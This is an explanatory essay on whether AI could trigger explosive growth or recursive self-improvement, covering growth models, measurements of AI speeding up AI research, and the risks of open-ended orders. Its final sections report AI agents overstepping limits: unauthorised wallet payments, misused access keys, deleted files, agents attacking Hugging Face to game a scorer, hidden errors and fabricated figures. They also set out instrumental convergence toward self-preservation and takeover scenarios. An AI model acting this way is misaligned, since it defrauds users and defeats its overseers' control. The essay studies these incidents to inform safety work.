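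These rates apply to an economy that has already reorganised around making machinery. To get there, construction would have to rise from about 5 to 20 percent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Today's economy makes few robots and is short of the tools to make more, so Binder expects its first overall doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

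Binder's result is strong evidence that factories can physically reproduce quickly, but not that AI will soon be able to run them. He says that current systems are not close to doing everything a skilled employee can, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. He also measures physical goods rather than GDP, the market value of what an economy produces. When machines make more machines, goods become so cheap that prices no longer give a useful comparison. If haircuts and babysitting stayed scarce, GDP could rise much more slowly than steel output.

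### From profit to more computing

The order "make money" could start a similar loop. Suppose a company runs an AI system that earns more than it costs:

1. The company spends the profit on more computing.
2. It uses the computing to run more copies of the system, or to train a better one.
3. The extra copies or the better system earn more money, and the company repeats the process.

If the company only runs more copies of the AI, this is self-replication, with chips in place of robots. If it trains a better model, the AI has contributed to its successor by earning the money for it. This is hardly the self-improvement Good had in mind, since people did all the research.

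In its early stages, most of the loop's growth would come from cheaper chips. If the system's profits let the company spend 10 percent more on computing each year, and the price of computing halves every two years, the company's computing power grows by about 56 percent a year, and profits account for only a small part of that. The time each step takes also limits the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, making new chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years.

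Even if competition between copies of the same machine leaves an individual owner with no profits to reinvest, the loop can still run through the whole economy, because customers can save part of what they gain from lower prices. In the growth formula, s is everybody's saving, not just the owner's.

Hall argued in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) that a money-making machine would usually do better to trade than to spend its earnings on improving itself. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked on AI and related sciences. One more human-level researcher would add about a thirty-thousandth to their progress, so a machine that worked alone on its own design would hardly improve. If it instead worked as an accountant and bought new hardware every year with its salary, it would benefit from the work of the whole computer industry. It might get better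 at designing chips, but so would Intel, so buying them would still be the better deal.

Hall says his conclusion holds even if the machine reinvests everything it earns and the industry needs only a hundredth as many researchers as he assumed. His argument is convincing for one machine of roughly human ability in an open market, which fairly describes Luna or Claudius, the agents that ran the shops. It is weaker for a machine with a skill nobody sells, or in a market where the leading company keeps its best improvements to itself.

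Hall's argument also doesn't remove the self-improvement loop, because someone has to make the better software that the accountant buys, and increasingly that could be another AI. Hall imagines the 30,000 researchers resigning, handing their jobs to 30,000 machines and spending their salaries on the machines' computing. With cheaper chips and better software, the machines do the work of about 5 billion people a decade later. He treats this as an upper limit, because new technologies level off and the slowest part of a system holds back the rest. So with trade, self-improvement happens across the market rather than within a single machine. Whether it then speeds up depends on the strength of the research loop.

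### Why Good and Yudkowsky meant something stronger

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warns that an intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis" as a general economic speedup. He points out that Hanson's model contains no agent smarter than every human and doesn't address whether such an agent could invent a still smarter one. Good's argument is about machines that would produce ideas beyond human reach, whereas millions of competent robots could fill the world with houses without producing any such ideas.

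Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If all 1.0006 had come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium, but the need to build new factories would slow a robot economy much as the late neutrons slowed the reaction. In his scenario for an explosion, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, and needs no new factory until it is far more capable.

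He also thinks such an explosion might never show up in growth figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as expecting growth to stay at 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. So fast growth and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

A self-replicating economy could still have feedback that speeds up its growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that twice as many factories make twice as many goods, so if the larger population of AIs also finds *any* improvement in efficiency, output more than doubles. Hanson got a similar result when he let technology improve with production experience. In his equations, cutting the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 turned steady growth into growth that kept accelerating. He left this effect out of his main estimates to keep them conservative.

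Aghion and colleagues go further with an example in which machines take over only some of the tasks in production and research, yet output still becomes infinite at a finite date, without an intelligence explosion as such. When machines do half the tasks in each, this happens only if technology has a strong enough effect on output. The example includes a research loop, since more output pays for more machines that help find ideas, but the machines need not become smarter than people.

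Recursive self-improvement does not seem necessary for a Singularity-like phase. But the owners of general-purpose machines would probably set some of them to AI research anyway, so calculations that leave out self-improvement are useful mainly as a lower estimate of growth once machines can do all the work.

### What could slow a machine economy down?

Oil is the material most likely to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. Metals matter less, because mining is a small part of output and copper mines would need only two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the economy's first several doublings. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries, or on nuclear power, would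 double about every 17 or 18 months instead of every 10 or 11. Growth would fall below the Singularity-like threshold only in a much worse case, such as if all mining and drilling needed 20 times as much equipment. Output would then double in a little over four years, growing about 18 percent a year.

Energy sets a more distant limit. According to Trammell and Korinek, sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every year would need all that sunlight within about twelve years, and one that grew by 16 percent a year would need it in 57. Long before then, either economy would have to use energy more efficiently or get it from somewhere else. A Singularity-like phase could still happen, but one based on present methods would be unlikely to last more than a decade or two at the faster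 rates.

Land and other fixed resources limit growth because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at under 5 percent. In their standard model, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of output that goes to things people can't accumulate, such as labour and land. Machines and buildings earn a third of income today, so if technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, output per person grows by about 2.25 percent. If machines replaced labour and only the 5 percent for resources remained fixed, output would grow by 30 percent a year.

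Growth then stays at 30 percent instead of accelerating. It also stops if technology stops improving, because replication alone can't sustain growth forever when a resource is fixed. The calculation assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land, for example by building upwards. If they can't, output eventually grows only as fast as people or machines learn to use land better.

The last limit is work that only people can do, either because machines fail at it or because customers want a person. Binder responds that workers can move into that work. If people must still do one task in 20, and everybody moves into those tasks, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in a little over four years. If people had to do a third of all tasks, the limit would be threefold, and the economy would reach it in about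 19 months. Binder expects engineers to automate the last few tasks before then. That is plausible for tasks that are merely difficult for machines, but it doesn't apply to tasks that customers or the law reserve for people.

Economists disagree about how strict this limit is. In Hanson's model, reserving work worth 5 percent of output for people only lengthens the doubling time from 18 to 27 months, because extra machines can partly compensate for scarce human services. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines mostly can't, so growth is limited by "what is essential but hard to improve". They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved far less, because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency.

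Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such weak links would restrain a growth explosion. In preliminary figures for major US industries, machine productivity has risen at least five percentage points a year faster than the combined productivity of labour and general technology. Past automation therefore helped growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The fewer tasks people still do, the more each of those tasks holds back the rest.

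Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, was also sceptical that any one invention could produce very fast growth. He wrote that even free electricity would have only a small effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is its delivery. To produce very fast growth, an invention would have to improve nearly every kind of investment, including the worst that people still make. He thought the accumulation of all new technologies might improve investment this broadly in about a century and a half. A machine would meet Hanson's condition if it could do any job, but not if it could do only most office jobs.

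A self-replicating economy should be visible in advance, since someone would have to order the robots, machine tools and power stations first. Trammell and Korinek looked for signs of it in 2025. Growth was not rising, workers' share of income had fallen little, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence of an explosion driven by machines that make machines. They add that if an explosion began in research, there might be almost no warning in such figures.

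## Is AI research by AI strong enough to accelerate itself?

The companies that build AI systems already use them to build the next ones, so the feedback loop that Good described exists, but it might be too weak to keep speeding itself up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that handing more work to AI is speeding up the company's research, but calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor unaided, "not inevitable". In the growth models, such a loop fades if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and only measurement can show which effect is larger. An explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design machines, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

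### Three numbers multiplied together

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR has tried to measure it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or computing. Their loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms make a model more capable for the same amount of computing.
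2. A more capable model adds to the research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

Each step has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of all three. If the product is 0.6, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 25 percent. AI has helped a good deal, but progress still depends on new staff and chips. Progress feeds itself when the product is above 1. At 1.1, for example, the rounds are 10 percent, 11 percent, 12.1 percent, and so on.

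### Where 15 percent and 9 percent come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

1. *Research effort to algorithms.* The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. Staff numbers and chips have each grown about threefold a year. Algorithms have therefore improved as fast as research effort has grown, and the elasticity is 1.
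2. *Algorithms to capability.* Models score about 4.5 points higher for every doubling of training computing, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 in the units of the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing.
3. *The threshold.* The product reaches 1 if the remaining elasticity is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.
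4. *The estimate.* In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, said that AI made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 percent multiply to about four.

If each point raised their productivity by 15 percent, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive. On these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.6.

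The 9 percent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point is probably rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average of 9 percent is consistent with a gain of 3 percent for the first point and 15 percent for the latest.

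The threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The table keeps everything else in the calculation the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Elasticity of algorithms to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All four rates come from published estimates. If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 percent is already enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

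### Why Naam sees a much larger gap

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, starts from the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but argues that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive gains and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

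Fairly ordinary assumptions produce a gap of that size. Suppose AI has doubled engineers' productivity since early 2025, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and that labour counts for half of research effort. Research effort would then have risen by about 40 percent over the 16 points, or 2.2 percent per point. That makes the strength of the loop 0.14, and it would have to be seven times stronger for AI research to accelerate itself. So the size of the gap depends heavily on how much one believes engineers who say that AI has made them four times as productive.

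In late September, Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. He admitted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Less than six weeks later, METR published an estimate that drew on models he could not have seen.

### What METR found at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

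METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speed-up, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that estimate is right and Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, then without AI it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace. People still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the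 cuts by saying that the details would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgment.

The unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. They rule out the view that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the rate of progress. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

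A doubled pace does not show that the loop has passed a strength of 1, because a loop of strength 0.6 can also raise the pace while AI takes over more of the research, and Anthropic kept adding staff and chips. The evidence closest to testing the threshold comes from informal polls in October, in which employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Five successive gains of 15 percent amount to a doubling, so if the polls were accurate and the models had improved by fewer than five points in between, the gain per point would have been above the threshold of 15 percent. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed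 up the whole company equally.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the polls are roughly what one should expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. AI capability comes from better software and from more training computing. If software supplies half the progress and computing keeps its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's range is two to three times.
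2. Finding better software takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments does not speed up, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Months into the acceleration, the figure has to be higher, perhaps ten.

Cotra's factor of ten means that each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day. That would achieve much more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. The calculation depends on the measured doubling being real and caused by AI. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times rather than two, the result is much smaller.

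Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step is a reason for caution, because the speed-up of researchers has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, and has to grow even faster for the pace to rise. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and have little confidence in that conclusion.

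### Can AI decide what to investigate?

Much of the dispute is about research taste, which OpenAI's researchers found lacking in their agents. Two tests from 2026 gave conflicting evidence.

Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

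In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole research projects, based on the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and open internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

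The researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas similar to the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets, picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Their instructions required them to consult AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

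A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions. Still, there were only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and were already committed to another approach themselves. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS ran its process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time, though scores of 1 and 2 are too low for this inconsistency to explain much.

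Both results can be right, because a researcher who chooses well when asked can still mismanage a whole project. In a shadow evaluation, the agent must also manage its own week, notice when an approach has failed and judge when an answer is good enough. The shop-running agents lacked these skills.

A company can greatly speed up its AI research by having people choose the questions and letting agents do the rest, which is largely how Anthropic works now. This does not necessarily require agents that can write a good paper. A loop that runs without people also needs the skills that agents still lack.

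### If machines did all the research

The estimate of 9 percent is for research in which people still do much of the work. Full automation would change the calculation, because research labour would then grow with the efficiency of AI software, as in Ord's example. Ignoring the need for experiments, progress would speed up if λ/β, the ratio from the Jones model, were above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown.

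*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough note from Forethought, applies the same ratio to three loops. The ratio is the number of times the result doubles when the total research put into it doubles. A ratio above 1 means progress accelerates.

| Loop | Doublings of the result per doubling of input | Odds that it accelerates by itself |
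|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | About 1, perhaps slightly more | 50% |
| AI designs better chips | About 4 | 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | Above 1 | 80% |

Past software gives mixed evidence. The ratio was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. One estimate for AI software that also counts new abilities is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the odds that AI research can accelerate itself are about even.

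For chips, Davidson and his co-authors start from a ratio of 5 and lower it to 3, since human thinking is only part of what goes into chip research. They double that to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable models, then cut it to 4 because the easy gains are running out. They lower the odds further because some experts think chip technology is near its limits. For chip production, as with the self-replicating factories, any improvement in robot design is enough to put the ratio above 1.

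The ratios add up when loops run together. A software loop at 0.7 and a chip-design loop at 0.5 would each fade alone, but together they would accelerate because their sum, 1.2, is above 1. The odds of acceleration are therefore about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent when chip production is added. These odds are judgments that assume AI has already automated the work, and they leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, because building a chip factory takes years.

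*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds such links into a model of the whole economy. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

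This result need not contradict the first calculation, because the two papers address different questions, and Basil Halperin is an author of both. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop sustains itself, while the simulation starts with software research already fully automated and adds the effect of economic growth. Its result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the forecast is only as reliable as that assumption. Real generation times also rule out reaching infinity, as Ord argued, though they would permit very fast growth.

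### Experiments, and a crowd of identical researchers

AIs doing research need computing to test ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, while the rest went into experiments. A company with ten times as much research labour and the same chips would find improvements about three times as fast if labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other. It would find them no faster if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test. Attempts to measure which case is closer to the truth have been inconclusive.

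Self-improvement may also be limited by the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress has been faster for very large models than for small ones, so some improvements may help only when a company also trains at a larger scale. In that case, AI that improved only its own software would stall until new chips arrived. Local opposition can delay this expansion too, and it led to the collapse of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

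Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a problem that the usual models leave out, the difficulty of doing research in parallel. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new ideas. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work, run the parts at the same time and combine the results. No number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to test one change before trying the next.

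Trammell calls the means of dividing up research *parallelization technology*, and sees three possible outcomes:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, later and more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and the rate then stops climbing.

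For example, suppose a company's tools could coordinate 100 times as many AI researchers as it has now. If the number of researchers doubles every six months and the tools' capacity doubles every two years, then after about four and a half years the company will have more researchers than its tools can coordinate. From then on, research effort doubles only every two years.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and gives several reasons why the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together may not constrain it much. AI researchers can share their entire memory without years of training, so that limit may jump when machines replace people. Each AI researcher could also become cleverer. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr, but developers may learn to make copies of a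 model think differently. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so he suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem and recording when extra agents stop helping.

### Sandberg's limiting factors and the replies

An older exchange covers the same ground more broadly. In 2011 Sandberg asked an email discussion group what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can improve itself, and listed seven candidates. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, both AI researchers, answered each of them. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, sets out the answers:

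| Limiting factor | Reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Governments and companies would pour money into any AI that came close |
| Slow experiments | More and cleverer scientists find faster ways to experiment |
| Complex software | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Scarce hardware | This would slow only the start, since hardware gets cheaper |
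| Limited bandwidth | Researchers can split the work into parts that need little communication |
| The speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that electronics could run about 1,000 times faster before this mattered |

Their claim covers only what would follow from an AI that can compete with the best human researchers. They say that a machine fit only for general household work would not set off an explosion. They count a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human ability as an explosion, even if it took a century.

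The reply about investment has held up well, but the reply about experiments is weaker. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that laboratories today are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit on the speed of experiments. In AI research, both shortages are expected, because a sensible company moves money between salaries and chips until another dollar on either brings the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they use a company's spending to estimate how much each input matters.

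Later work also somewhat weakens two other replies. Faster hardware would get around complex software, but it takes longer to arrive. The second reply relies on splitting work into separate parts, an ability that Trammell thinks may fall behind. None of this shows that an explosion is unlikely. The limits seem to slow progress by an unknown amount, and the two authors conceded that even the smallest unexpected factor might control the pace.

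### An acceleration could stay narrow

To speed up its own development, AI needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, and the group considers this more likely in the near term, mostly in work that is easy to check.

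The narrow loop can also stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing, and that AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they cut that process's computing to a thousandth, the whole training run still needs just over half the original amount. Progress speeds up, then stops until somebody improves the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A chip routine that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency.

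In such a world, an AI told to "find new physics" might do very well wherever the work was mathematics, while one told to "make money" might still run a shop with an unsold $48 book. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might spill over. An AI that is good only at improving benchmark scores could discover how to make models learn from very few examples while they work, an ability Luna has needed since it opened.

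## What are the dangers of open-ended orders?

Even if AI research never speeds itself up, a machine that can carry out an order such as "make money" could do great harm. It could follow the order literally, in ways its owner would never have accepted. It could gather resources and resist attempts to stop it, because both help with almost any aim. It could also do exactly what its owner wants when the owner wants something terrible. Faster progress would leave people less time to react.

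### From lawful trade to fraud

Suppose an owner tells a machine to "make money" and nothing else, and the machine starts selling kettles online. Each of these steps raises its takings:

1. It buys kettles for $12 and sells them for $20.
2. It charges $35 to customers who seem to be in a hurry.
3. It advertises "only 3 left" with 400 in the warehouse.
4. It writes its own five-star reviews.
5. It promises refunds for broken kettles and doesn't pay them.
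6. It takes payment for 5,000 kettles that it never ordered, then closes the shop.

Most owners would want the machine to stop at step 1, or perhaps step 2. But the order only names a quantity to increase, and step 6 increases it just as step 1 does. A human manager with the same order would stop because of things the owner never mentioned, such as the law, a dislike of lying and a fear of prison. The machine also needs limits, and they have to come from somewhere other than the order.

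Suleyman added the word "legally" to his million-dollar test, but that offers limited protection. Step 2 is lawful in many places. In the later steps, a machine that aims only to maximize its expected balance would treat legal penalties as a cost. If fake reviews bring in $3,000 and carry a 2 percent chance of a $50,000 fine, the fine costs $1,000 on average and the reviews are still profitable. The owner could add a rule against upsetting customers, but the easiest way to comply might be to hide the complaints page. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 reached step 5 when it left a refund unpaid.

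A cleverer machine wouldn't necessarily stop sooner. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* explains that, if the orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent system would not realise that a simplistic aim is foolish and replace it with a worthier one. Today's language models understand ordinary intentions well, and would presumably recognise that no owner wants step 6, but this understanding doesn't always determine what they do.

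### Models that questioned themselves and went ahead

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family on a task that involved a payment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model paid from a cryptocurrency wallet the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the wallet was public, that anyone could steal the funds at any time, and that they were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its request, after repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical.

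By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of this kind, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes a model that used somebody else's access key without permission while answering a routine question, then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR rates incidents separately for how far an agent knowingly exceeds the user's intended scope and for how much it does to conceal this, both of which fraud generally requires.

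A machine can also cause harm by misreading its orders. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases after misinterpreting their instructions and permissions.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. OpenAI itself cautions against using them to estimate a rate, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The list is also incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. The company had not disclosed this because it resembled incidents it had already shared.

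Forlini quotes an explanation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. When a scoring program doesn't detect cheating during training, it still rewards the model, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. A shop owner makes the same mistake by paying a manager according to sales and never reading the complaints.

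### Why almost any aim favours money and staying switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that agents with very different final aims will tend to share some *instrumental goals*, which they pursue only as a means to something else. People call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The machine has an aim that extends into the future, and it ranks possible actions by how well they serve that aim.
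2. More money, computing power and access would help with almost any such aim.
3. If people switch the machine off or change its aim, it is less likely to achieve the original one.
4. The machine is capable enough to notice this and act on it.
5. Nothing else in its aim or its circumstances outweighs these advantages.
6. So it will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and protect its aim, whatever the aim is.

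Suppose the kettle seller expects to earn $1,000 a month for another six months, and there is a 10 percent chance that its owner is about to stop it. Preventing that would be worth $600 on average, so if the machine ranks actions only by the final balance, it would spend up to that much to keep running. A machine looking for new physics would have the same reason to keep its laboratory.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an agent's usual incentive to keep its goals can have exceptions when other agents respond to those goals. For example, an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. This works only if the others can tell that it will honour its contracts.

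A broader objection is to the first premise. Developers train AI assistants on human writing and then train them to be helpful, so an assistant may behave more like a person doing a job than like a device for maximising a number. A shop's manager does not usually try to stop the owner from closing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that resources and continued operation may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

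That seems right, but it leaves open what training produces. Developers also reward agents for finishing long, difficult tasks, and an agent that has learned to finish almost no matter what comes close to satisfying the first premise.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company investigating what went wrong. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing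 AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to gain reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

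Some of the agents' behavior fits the theory well, since some stopped working on their own tasks to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the evidence on self-preservation goes against the theory. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and that several ended their runs early as a result. They seem to have cared more about the group's project than about their own survival.

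Fortune (2026) points out that the models had not chosen their own goal, since OpenAI had set them a hacking test, and that the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards for it. A commenter under Cotra's post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. Both points are fair, but neither shows that open-ended orders are safe. Instrumental convergence is the claim that trying very hard at an ordinary task is enough to lead to dangerous behavior. "Make money" is also worse than an impossible test question in one respect, because no amount of success completes it.

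One of the agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents, which matters for any machine that divides its work among copies of itself.

Anthropic later admitted that its models had escaped a test environment too, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Cotra feels that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack is more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She also says these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

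### When the machine does what its owner wants

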